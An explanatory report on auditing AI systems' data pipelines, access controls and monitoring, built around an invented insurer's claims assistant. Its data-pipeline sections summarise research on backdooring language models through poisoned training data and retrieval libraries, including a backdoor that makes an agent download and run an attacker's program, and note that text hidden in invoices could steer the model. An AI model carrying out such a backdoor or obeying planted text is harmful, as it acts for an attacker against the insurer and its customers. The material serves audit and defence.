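# Auditing AI data pipelines, access controls, output monitoring and fallback procedures as evidence of trustworthy AI

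## What an AI assurance audit examines and reports

An AI assurance audit is an independent examination of an AI system in use, reported to people who cannot inspect the system themselves. The auditor checks the system, and how its owner runs it, against written requirements. Much of the audit covers how data reaches the model, who and what can access the system, how staff monitor its outputs, and what happens when it fails. A bank or insurer that uses a large language model has usually bought it from another company and can't look inside it. But the bank or insurer sets up most of the processes and controls around the model itself, and these leave records that an outsider can check.

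The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it broadly, as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, a product or an organisation. Auditors use it more narrowly to mean an independent party's statement, backed by evidence, on whether something meets stated criteria. The name for this work is also unsettled. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit-software company Caseware prefers "assurance over AI" to "AI audit", because "AI audit" is also used to mean auditing company accounts with AI.

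### Three parties and a yardstick

An assurance engagement has three parties. The organisation runs the system and makes a claim about it, for example that it protects customers' data. The auditor tests the claim. The reader of the report has to decide whether to buy from the organisation, insure it or license it, but has no practical way to test the claim.

An auditor needs criteria, which are written requirements to judge against. "The organisation removes a departing employee's access within one working day" can be tested, because two auditors with the same records should reach the same answer, whereas "The system is secure" is too vague. The UK government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Criteria are still the weak part of AI audits. Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University's Stern School of Business, asked the Journal of Accountancy what definition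 auditors are testing against, and guessed that Europe would supply it.

The auditor tests controls against the criteria. A control is a rule, procedure or technical measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure, such as a lock on a server room or a weekly review of the system's mistakes.

### An invented example: the claims assistant

In this invented example, an insurer sells home-contents policies, partly through a bank that offers them to its mortgage customers. The insurer's claims assistant is a language model that reads 10,000 claims a day, looks up the policy documents and approves payments of up to €500. Larger or doubtful claims go to a human handler. The bank wants evidence that the arrangement is sound, so the insurer hires an auditor and the bank reads the report.

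A claim passes through the invented system in the steps below. At each of them an auditor would find something to test.

| Step | What happens | What an auditor would test |
|---|---|---|
| Claim arrives | A customer sends a form, photographs and an invoice | Whether the insurer checks incoming files, and whether text hidden in an invoice could steer the model |
| Policy documents load | A nightly job copies current policy wordings into a searchable store | Whether the store holds the approved versions, and who can alter them |
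| Model runs | The model receives the claim along with the insurer's standing instructions | Which model version ran, and who can change the instructions |
| Customer lookup | The assistant opens the customer's record through its own account | Whether that account can read or change more than the task needs |
| Decision | The assistant approves the claim or passes it to a handler | Whether the log is complete, and whether people review a sample of decisions |
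| Payment | The payment system checks the €500 limit and sends the money | Whether the limit sits in the payment system, out of the model's reach |
| Failure | Claims go to human handlers if the model is down or staff stop trusting it | Whether anyone has rehearsed the switch |

The first two rows concern the data pipeline. The next two rows and the payment step mainly concern access, while the decision step concerns output monitoring. The last row is the fallback procedure, the planned way to continue or stop safely.

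### Where the four areas come from

The grouping can be traced to European policy. In April 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The summary in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) includes a fallback plan under technical robustness, and the quality and integrity of data and "legitimised access to data" under privacy and data governance. The Insight Centre's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* also has sub-headings for integrity of data, access to data and fallback plan.

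The guidelines came with a pilot checklist, which included questions about who could access users' data and under what circumstances, and whether a log recorded when, where, how, by whom and for what purpose someone had done so. Companies tested the checklist in the second half of 2019, and the final version was published in July 2020 as the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). An auditor could use several of its questions directly. These cover whether the organisation considered data poisoning (the manipulation of training data), whether there is a "stop button" or a procedure to abort an operation safely, and whether anyone planned a duplicate system, or a parallel one that might be conventional software, in case of faults.

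Output monitoring has no heading among the seven requirements, and questions about it appear in several places. The High-Level Expert Group on AI asks about mechanisms to detect and respond to undesirable effects on users under human oversight, and about a process to measure risks continuously under safety. The questions about access have also expanded since 2020. The expert group was mostly thinking of people who can access personal data. An auditor of the hypothetical claims assistant must also consider what the software can access, since the assistant has an account and can trigger payments.

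These four areas cover only part of what the expert group meant by trustworthy. They include much of robustness and data governance and some of human oversight, but largely leave out bias, explanations to the people affected, and effects on jobs and the environment. The list is also a self-assessment tool, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI does not guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements. Using such questions for assurance requires an outside assessor, firmer criteria and evidence.

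### Design, operation and the strength of the conclusion

An auditor assesses whether a control would meet its aim if it worked as described (design effectiveness) and whether it did work as described throughout a period, often six or twelve months (operating effectiveness).

The invented insurer, for example, requires a second engineer to approve every change to the assistant's standing instructions. If the software lets engineers approve their own changes from a second account, the control's design is faulty, even if the records look in order. If the design is sound, the auditor obtains the list of changes for the period and checks all of them, or a sample, for the second approval. A change without it is an exception, a tested instance in which the control did not work as described. One exception does not by itself lead to a negative conclusion in the report. The auditor asks why it happened,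 whether another control caught it and how many more there might be.

An audit's conclusion gives either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor tests extensively and gives a positive opinion that the controls were effective in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, chiefly interviews and analysis of figures, and states only that nothing came to light to suggest the controls were ineffective. Readers easily confuse the two, but limited assurance is much weaker because an auditor who examines less is less likely to find problems. Even with reasonable assurance, the tests may have missed some failures, and the auditor may know of others too small to be material. If the problems are serious, the auditor either qualifies the opinion, saying the controls were effective except for a named matter, or states that they were not effective.

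### Asking, watching, reading and redoing

Auditors use four basic procedures, which produce evidence of differing strength. Inquiry means asking the people who run a control how it works. It is quick and most audits begin with it, but it proves little alone because people describe how the control should work. Observation means watching someone carry out the control, though staff tend to be careful when an auditor is present, and one afternoon is weak evidence about a whole year. Inspection means examining documents, settings and logs. Reperformance means carrying out the control again independently and comparing the results.

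At the hypothetical insurer, an auditor testing the €500 limit could ask the payments manager about it, watch a few claims go through, and read the payment system's configuration. The auditor could also reperform the control by submitting a test claim for €501 in a copy of the system and checking whether the system stops it.

Real test plans mix these methods. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), written for audits of companies that build AI models, contain a seven-step test of secure development. The auditor first interviews the leaders of model development, then reads the policies to check that someone approved them and reviews them at least once a year. Next, the auditor gets a list of every model the company built or changed in the audit period and compares it with other records, such as training logs. The auditor then picks a sample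 and looks for the threat models, scan reports and test results that the policies require. Most of this is inquiry and inspection. The last step, which checks whether the company signs its model files and validates them before deployment, also allows reperformance, since an auditor can check a signature personally.

Comparing the lists is easy to overlook, but it is important because a sample can represent only the population it came from. Auditors use "population" to mean all the items to which a control should have applied. If the invented assistant writes a log entry only when it finishes a claim, claims on which it crashed halfway never appear in the log, and an auditor who samples from the log will miss them. The auditor can check for this gap by getting a count of the claims submitted through the web form from a separate system and comparing it with the total in the log.

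### How many items are enough

Auditors cannot check 10,000 claims a day by hand, so they draw samples. They use attribute sampling when they are checking each item for a yes-or-no result, such as whether the control worked.

Say that a fraction *p* of all items are exceptions. One item picked at random is then clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* items are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants a sample large enough that, if the exception rate were really as high as *p*, a completely clean result would turn up no more than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

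*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 5% the formula gives 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 items. If all 59 are clean, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the exception rate is below 5%. Solving the formula for *p* gives the 95% upper limit on the exception rate for a clean sample of any size.

| Items tested, all clean | Exception rate ruled out, at 95% confidence | That rate applied to 10,000 claims a day |
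|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 11% and above | about 1,100 claims |
| 59 | 5% and above | 500 claims |
| 149 | 2% and above | 200 claims |
| 299 | 1% and above | 100 claims |
| 2,995 | 0.1% and above | 10 claims |

The first row matters because audits of controls that operate many times a day commonly use samples of about 25. Samples of that size fit a looser standard, since 22 clean items are enough for 90% confidence that the rate is below 10%. That may be tolerable for checking that forms are signed, when someone else will catch the unsigned ones later, but it looks lenient for a check between a language model and a bank transfer.

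If one of the 59 items is an exception, the auditor can rule out only exception rates above roughly 7.8%. An auditor who expects one exception and still wants the 5% bound should plan for 93 items from the start. Population size hardly matters once it is large, so a sample of 59 supports nearly the same bound for a year of claims as for a week of them.

The formula assumes that the auditor picks at random from a complete population. Its result is an average over the whole period, which can hide a short, total failure. If the invented insurer's log of policy lookups breaks for three days in a year and works perfectly on the other 362, the exception rate is about 0.8%, and a random sample of 59 claims will miss those three days about 61% of the time. The count also gives every exception equal weight, whether the missing record belongs to a €20 claim or to a fraud.

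Auditors often skip large samples when they test ordinary software. A program that blocks payments above €500 will do so every time until someone changes it, so one test of each case is enough if the organisation controls changes to the program. This reasoning applies to the limit in the invented insurer's payment system, but not to the model's judgement about whether the policy covers a broken vase. A language model can answer two nearly identical claims differently, so one correct answer is poor evidence that the next will be correct.

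### The main sets of criteria, and the documents they lead to

Four sets of criteria come up most often, and they produce rather different pieces of paper.

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on a service provider's controls, under criteria set by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). According to the Journal of Accountancy, the related SOC 1 report deals with controls that matter for customers' financial reporting, and SOC 3 covers the same ground as SOC 2 in a version for general use. The SOC 2 criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory, and the organisation chooses which of the others to include. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on the design of the controls at a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, and it lists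 each test with its result, including exceptions, which makes it much more useful. None of the criteria is specific to AI, a gap that a newer standard, AIUC-1, is meant to fill.

Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. Such a system includes policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and the correction of faults. A certification body audits the system, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, and returns every year for a smaller check. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certification bodies, including the competence of their auditors. A certificate shows that the organisation has a working method for managing AI within a stated scope. It does not include a list of tests or a verdict on any individual model.

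The AI Controls Matrix, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has 247 control objectives in 18 domains. It is the most detailed of the four on AI itself, with objectives on topics such as input validation and the boundaries around AI agents. A company can assess itself by answering the Alliance's questionnaire and publishing the answers in a public registry, or an outside auditor can use the matrix as criteria. The Alliance also expects model providers to be independently assessed at least once a year. Its auditors are to obtain any existing SOC 2 Type 2 report or ISO certificate and confirm that its scope included the training environment, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure.

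The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing a fourth set, based on SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security and privacy controls. Each "overlay" adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST plans overlays for five uses, including language-model assistants, single agents and groups of agents. In October 2026 it renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". By then NIST had issued a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline for predictive AI, in January 2026. It had not issued an initial public draft, so an auditor can borrow ideas from the overlays but can't yet report against them.

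### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The EU AI Act turns some of the expert group's questions into legal duties, mainly for systems that it classes as high-risk. These duties match the four areas fairly closely. The European Commission's text of *Article 10* requires providers to manage the data sets they use for training, validation and testing, including the data's origin, labelling and cleaning. The Commission's text of *Article 15* covers resilience against data poisoning and against outsiders who try to alter a system's use or outputs. It mentions "backup or fail-safe plans" only as something that robustness measures "may include". By contrast, artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, partly so that people can monitor how they operate.

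None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Under the same regulation, a high-risk system already on the market before the rules start must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems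 for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own compliance. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, systems in points 2 to 8 of the annex's eight points go through "internal control" without a notified body, which is an officially designated outside assessor. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* explains that the provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation against the Act's requirements. Biometric systems, in point 1, need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the relevant product law, which often involves an outside assessor. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The European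 Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other Annex III systems, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

The invented claims assistant probably falls outside the high-risk rules altogether, because Annex III's insurance category covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, and this insurer insures furniture. Health insurers' claims systems may fall outside the rules too. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists software that checks whether a health claim is valid, or how much to pay, as an example outside the insurance category. In May, the Commission published its wider guidance on classification as a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

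The invented insurer commissions its audit because the bank wants one, and the insurer has a large say in what the auditor examines. Supkis Cheek, in the Journal of Accountancy, calls this stage "scope negotiation," in which the company first works out which risks it wants to guard against and then chooses criteria to address them. If the insurer picked a SOC 2 report on security alone, the auditor could give a clean opinion without testing whether human handlers can take over processing 10,000 claims a day.

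## Security of the data pipeline

An auditor who examines the data pipeline has to decide how far back to go. The invented insurer bought its language model, so another company had already collected and cleaned the training text. The insurer controls only the documents that its claims assistant looks up when handling a claim. If the auditor examines only the insurer's own systems, the bank has to rely on the word of the developer or the developer's auditor for the earlier stages.

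AI data pipelines have much the same stages everywhere. People collect, label, clean and store data, then use it to train a model or to fine-tune one, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Once the model is in service, software fetches documents for it to use, a step called retrieval.

| Stage | Typical threat | Usual control | Evidence the auditor requests | Test |
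|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | An outsider plants text on a website that the developer copies | List of approved sources, with checks at download | Source list, licences, download logs | Trace sampled files back to an approved source |
| Labelling | A careless or bribed worker labels examples wrongly | Two people label the same item, and managers slip in items with known answers | Instructions, worker IDs, disagreement rates | Relabel a sample without seeing the first labels |
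| Cleaning | A faulty script deletes good records or lets planted ones through | Reviewed scripts, and record counts before and after | Script history, filter settings, counts | Rerun the script on the stored input and compare results |
| Storage | Someone alters a file between cleaning and training | Limits on who can write, and a log of every change | Data inventory, change log, stored hashes | Recompute the hashes and match each change to an approval |
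| Training or fine-tuning | An engineer uses the wrong dataset or swaps the model file | A record that ties data, code and model together, and signed model files | Training logs, list of models, signatures | Match the data in the training log to the approved dataset |
| Retrieval | Someone edits a document, adds a false one or leaves an old one in place | Register of approved documents, and a regular comparison | Register, loading logs, export of the library | Compare the library with the register |

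An auditor can trace a sample from the data inventory to the files or from the files to the inventory. Starting from the inventory reveals entries with no data behind them, but only starting from the files can reveal data that nobody approved, including planted data.

The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors of model developers to sample the data inventory, include some sensitive and personal data in each sample, and check that they can trace that data from its source through training and testing to the deployed model. When a developer moves a large dataset to another site or cloud provider, the auditor looks for proof that it arrived unchanged. If someone carried it on a disk, the auditor reads the log of who had the disk and when.

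### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

Proof that a file is unchanged usually starts with a hash function, a program that turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, always gives 64 characters. If someone changes one comma in the file, the string comes out completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. A digital signature adds proof of who vouched for the file:

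1. The publisher computes the file's hash.
2. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that nobody else holds.
3. The recipient computes the hash again from the file that arrived.
4. The recipient checks the signature against the new hash, using the publisher's public key, which anyone may have. The check succeeds only if the file is identical to the one the publisher signed.

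An unsigned hash is weaker than a signed one because an attacker who can replace a file on a download page can usually replace the hash next to it too. An unsigned hash therefore helps only if the recipient got it from a separate source.

A provenance record lets an auditor check a file's history. For each step, a program records the hashes of the input files, the version of the script that ran, the hash of the output, and the account responsible. If each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it, nobody can rewrite an old entry without breaking all the later ones. The auditor can trace the model file in service back to the original data, recomputing the hashes at each step.

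A signature on a model file protects nothing if the deployment software never checks it. An auditor can test this by changing one byte in a copy of a signed file and trying to deploy the copy in a test environment, where the software should refuse it. Customers can't run this test when the model runs on its developer's servers, because they never hold the file. They see only a version name and have to trust that it is accurate.

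Even when every check passes, the checks show only that the file has not changed since someone signed it, and the file may have been bad already. Suppose an employee of the invented insurer deletes the flood exclusion from a draft policy, and the head of underwriting signs the draft without noticing. Every later hash and signature will match, and the assistant will pay flood claims. Someone who steals the private key can also sign any file. A provenance record exposes an unrecorded change between two steps, because the hash of the file that went into the later step matches no earlier output. But it cannot show what happened to the data before its first entry, and a valid signature on a model file does not by itself show anything about the model's training data.

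### The 2025 agency guidance

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* (2025) in May with two other US agencies and the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend that data owners sign the original version of a dataset, that each person who changes it sign the revision, and that data owners keep the history in a ledger that accepts new entries but no edits. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, they advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

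They sort the risks into three areas: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift.

The agencies' main worry about the supply chain is data that other people host. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, some of which expire. An attacker can buy an expired address and put new content there, and the next company to download the dataset will collect it. The agencies estimate that about $1,000 often buys enough of a dataset for an effective attack, and in some cases $60 does. To prevent this, whoever compiles the list can store a hash of each item, and the downloader can discard anything that no longer matches. Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known times, so an attacker can edit pages just before a snapshot, when it is too late for volunteers to undo the change first. The agencies cite an estimate that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They suggest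 that Wikipedia take its snapshots in random order, or freeze edits until someone has reviewed them.

The category of maliciously modified data includes deliberate poisoning, but also missing descriptions of data, statistical bias and duplicates, which can occur without an attacker. Recommended measures include screening for statistical outliers before each training run and adding more clean data to outweigh the bad data.

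Drift is a gradual change in the data that the system receives in use. It can have an ordinary cause, such as a supplier switching a field from miles to kilometres. As a rule of thumb, the agencies say that slow change suggests drift and sudden, dramatic change suggests tampering. This rule may catch crude sabotage, but it would miss a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that doesn't affect a model's outputs until the input contains a particular trigger.

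Much of this advice is too loose to use as audit criteria. The agencies call the filtering of web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor". An auditor would have to turn the advice into testable statements, such as "every file in the training store has a signed ledger entry dated before the training run".

### Articles 10 and 15(5) of the AI Act

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will be legally binding from December 2027, but they are hardly more specific. Article 10 lists what a provider's data governance must address and does not mention poisoning. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the list includes the origin, labelling and cleaning of the data, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, the provider's assumptions about what the data measure, possible biases, and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible",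 free of errors. A planted document is a kind of error, but the article is mainly about quality and bias.

According to the European Commission's text of Article 15(5), a provider's security measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components (model poisoning). Model poisoning matters most to companies that build on someone else's model. Because of the qualifier "where appropriate", a provider can argue that its system needed no such measure, and an auditor would then have to judge that argument. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also found shortcomings in the provisions and hope that technical standards will fix them.

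Neither Article 10 nor Article 15 mentions a library of documents that a model consults during use. Article 10 covers training, validation and testing data. Article 15(5) covers inputs designed to make a model err, which may include a false document in such a library, but a provider could read it more narrowly.

### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers used to measure poisoning by that share. By this measure, large models seem fairly safe, because developers train them on more text and an attacker who needs to poison 0.1% of it has to write far more.

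The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training text. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

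Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns the pattern writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a score of how improbable a text is to a language model, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack worked on all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but it failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. That model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

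The researchers also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again determined the attack's success, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This setup is closer to the situation of a company that adapts a purchased model with its own records.

The result casts doubt on the agencies' advice to outweigh poisoned data with clean data. Clean data may still help if the model is trained on it after the poisoned data. In a related test, a backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

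The experiment tested only a simple behavior, producing gibberish, and the team did not check whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading models, and that 250 documents may not be enough to teach a model something as complex as stealing data.

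### Later results

An attacker must still get the documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would make it. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They did not post anything on live sites. They swapped their own text into the stored copies and ran these through the usual extraction and filtering software. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. The chance of success for a page picked at random is therefore

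0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the training set has to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues allow for a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. The attacker would post far fewer comments, since only about 6,300 of the 190,000 pages would have a comment section. The estimate assumes that those sites accept automated comments, but some would block them.

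In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then post-trained them on clean data to act as agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger was a folder path containing the word "anthropic", and the planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program. With roughly half a million poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text, the largest model did this at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. For a rarer trigger that an attacker has to insert, the figure was 10.5%. When the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rarer trigger still worked on 1.4% of requests, though they trained only one model at that level.

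A backdoor can survive clean post-training, but there is still no evidence for a dangerous one planted with 250 documents. The results on model size are also mixed. Hu and colleagues' attack grew stronger in larger models. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another, and larger models kept less of it after post-training, with under 15% of the original effect remaining at 709 million parameters and about 40% at 65 million. The two teams planted very different behaviours, and both used small models by current standards.

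In Hu and colleagues' tests of 4-billion-parameter models, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean one averaged 58.3%, so auditors could not have detected the backdoor from these scores.

### Why auditors do not read the training data

Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned and an auditor reads a random 10,000. The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned document is

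1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 2.5%

A sample of 10,000 documents has a 97.5% chance of containing no poisoned ones, in which case the auditor learns next to nothing from reading it. For a 95% chance of including one, the sample would need about 1.2 million documents. Reading them at one minute each would take 20,000 hours, or about eleven years of full-time work. The auditor would also have to recognise the poison. Gibberish is easy to spot, but one of Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents was a programmer's note about a routine repair that mentioned the trigger and the harmful command in passing.

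Sampling works for approvals and sign-offs because an organisation can tolerate a few exceptions, but in a data pipeline an exception rate of 0.00025% may be enough to do harm.

To examine how data enters the pipeline, auditors list every route into the training store and ask which people, programs and outside sources can use it. Then they test the check on each route. An auditor might put a harmless marked file into a copy of the pipeline through an unapproved route and see whether it arrives. The auditor can also compare the number of files in the store with the number that passed the check, because a surplus in the store means there is an unlisted route. This approach works even when bad files are rare, because a sound check applies to every file that passes through it.

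### The objection about web data

This approach does not cover text scraped from the web, because anyone can publish there and so add to the data. The NSA and its partners concede that such datasets have no trusted curators and no original version to hash. Language models are trained mostly on this kind of text, so the largest part of the pipeline has the least assurance.

One defence is to restrict data sources. The agencies recommend that organisations without the resources to vet web-crawled data avoid using it for now. Those that do use it could accept an item only if it appears on many separate sites, although an attacker could use automated commenting software to post it that widely. NIST (2026) has proposed several relevant controls for its overlay on predictive AI, including provenance, proof that components are authentic, and limits on inputs to trusted sources and approved formats.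 Restricting sources is realistic for fine-tuning data and document libraries. It is much harder for a general-purpose language model, which needs more text than trusted publishers are likely to supply. A company that buys a finished model can't restrict the sources it was trained on.

Developers can also filter the data, and an auditor can test the filter by planting known poison in a copy of the dataset and counting how much gets through. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested a new filter that caught 98.44% of poisoned items on average and wrongly flagged 5.38% of clean ones, while the best earlier method caught 46.90% of poisoned items. If the new filter did as well on web text, about 4 of 250 poisoned documents would remain, and an attacker would need to plant about 16,000 to get 250 through. The developer would also lose over 5 million of every 100 million clean documents. But the tests used datasets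 that include images, so the figures may not apply to plain text. Hu and colleagues expect poison that reads like ordinary prose to be hard to filter. A filter test also covers only the attacks that the tester thought of.

The remaining option is to test the finished model for backdoors. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and tried to recover the triggers with access to the models' inner workings but not their training data. Three methods that search automatically for suspicious inputs never found the planted trigger. A cruder method, which tested about 24,000 candidates one by one, found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates. An auditor could try every token in a model's vocabulary, but not every possible phrase. Hughes and colleagues also found that poisoned models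 often became easier to talk out of their safety rules in general, which is a useful warning sign.

Another approach looks for poisoned text that the model memorised. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. The scanner lets the model write freely, in case it reproduces such text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this technique on a backdoor built for the study, and only 1 of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

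None of these replies would support a positive opinion that a large language model is free of poison. An auditor can report which measures the developer took and how they performed in tests. If no one tested the training data, the auditor should state that the opinion does not cover it. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to limit and check what an agent does than to guarantee clean data. In the invented example, the €500 limit in the payment system applies whether or not someone poisoned the model.

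### The claims assistant's policy library

Retrieval is easier both to secure and to attack than training data. In most systems, software cuts the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question comes in, the software finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and pastes them into the model's input. An attacker can therefore write a passage that resembles an expected question and contains a false answer. The passage can take effect at the next lookup, without any retraining of the model. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports a success rate above 90% for PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants five documents for each targeted question.

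Suppose an insurer's AI assistant relies on a library of 1,200 policy wordings. Someone who can write to the library could add a page stating that jewellery claims need no receipt, and the assistant might then approve every such claim under €500. The library is small enough for the auditor to check every document rather than a sample. The underwriting department keeps a signed register with the hash of each approved wording. The auditor exports the library, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the register. Any extra, missing or altered document is an exception.

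That comparison does not cover the passages, which are what the model reads. If the software fails to delete old passages when a policy changes, the assistant may keep quoting wording that is no longer in the library. To check for this, the auditor can withdraw a wording in a test copy, wait for the nightly job and search the passages for a sentence from it. The auditor can also use the test copy to test the job itself, by putting an unapproved document in the source folder and checking that the job rejects it and alerts someone.

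An authentic document can still be the wrong version for a claim. A customer whose window broke in March is covered by the policy wording in force in March, even if the insurer approved a new one in April. To test for this, the auditor picks 59 claims at random, reads in the log which passages the assistant received and from which version, and checks whether that version was in force on the date of the damage. If the log doesn't record the passages, nobody can reconstruct why the assistant approved a claim, and the auditor would report that as a weakness in the control's design.

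Customers' photographs and invoices need different treatment because they come from strangers, and a signature would prove only that a stranger sent them. The insurer has to accept these files, but it can keep them out of the library. It could easily let them in by mistake. If it stored settled claims as examples for the assistant to consult, every customer could in effect write to the library. An auditor should ask whether anything a customer sends can end up there.

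## Access management for people, software and AI agents

The signed register protects the invented insurer's policy library only if different people control the register and the library. Someone who can both edit the library and sign the register could change a policy wording and record its new hash, and the auditor would see no mismatch. Most controls around an AI system also depend on an assumption about who can change them. In an access audit, the auditor tests those assumptions by finding out what the organisation has to protect, who or what can reach it, and whether they need that access.

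| What needs protection | Who or what normally reaches it | What too much access allows |
|---|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning data | Data engineers, labelling suppliers, pipeline software | Planting examples, copying personal data |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | A few of the developer's engineers, the servers that run the model | Copying the model and running it without safeguards |
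| System prompt (the model's standing instructions) and configuration | Product engineers, deployment software | Changing how the model handles every case at once |
| Logs | Security staff, monitoring software | Reading customers' data, erasing traces |
| Connected tools, such as payments or email | AI agents, human operators | Moving money, sending data out |

Some accounts with this access belong to employees or suppliers' staff. Others are service accounts, which programs use to log in to other programs. Service accounts are easy to neglect because no person logs in with them regularly and notices when something is odd. An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, may have its own service account or work through an employee's account.

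The goal is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. The security criteria for SOC 2 reports cover least privilege and separation of duties, so auditors have long tested these controls for people and ordinary software.

### An access audit, step by step

The auditor first needs a complete list of accounts. At the invented insurer, the IT department supplies a list of 212 accounts that can reach the claims assistant or its data. The auditor gets the year's sign-in records directly from the systems and counts 219 different accounts. Five of the seven missing accounts belonged to people who left during the year, and were missing because the list included only accounts that existed on the day of the export. The other two are access keys that an engineer created in the cloud provider's console, outside the company directory. This comparison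 misses accounts that nobody used all year, so the auditor also exports the accounts from each system, including the database and the model supplier's administration page, and looks for any that aren't in the directory.

Next, the auditor compares each account's rights with its owner's role. An account may allow more than its listed rights show. For example, an analyst with read-only access to the deployment scripts also has the rights of any key left in them. To check for such gaps, the auditor can log in with a test account for each role and try actions that the role should not allow.

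Many organisations ask managers to confirm their staff's access rights every quarter. Managers often see only cryptic names for the rights, and approving everything is the quickest way to finish. The auditor therefore checks the timestamps, because a manager who confirmed 180 rights in two minutes did not read them. The auditor also checks that the rights managers rejected were removed.

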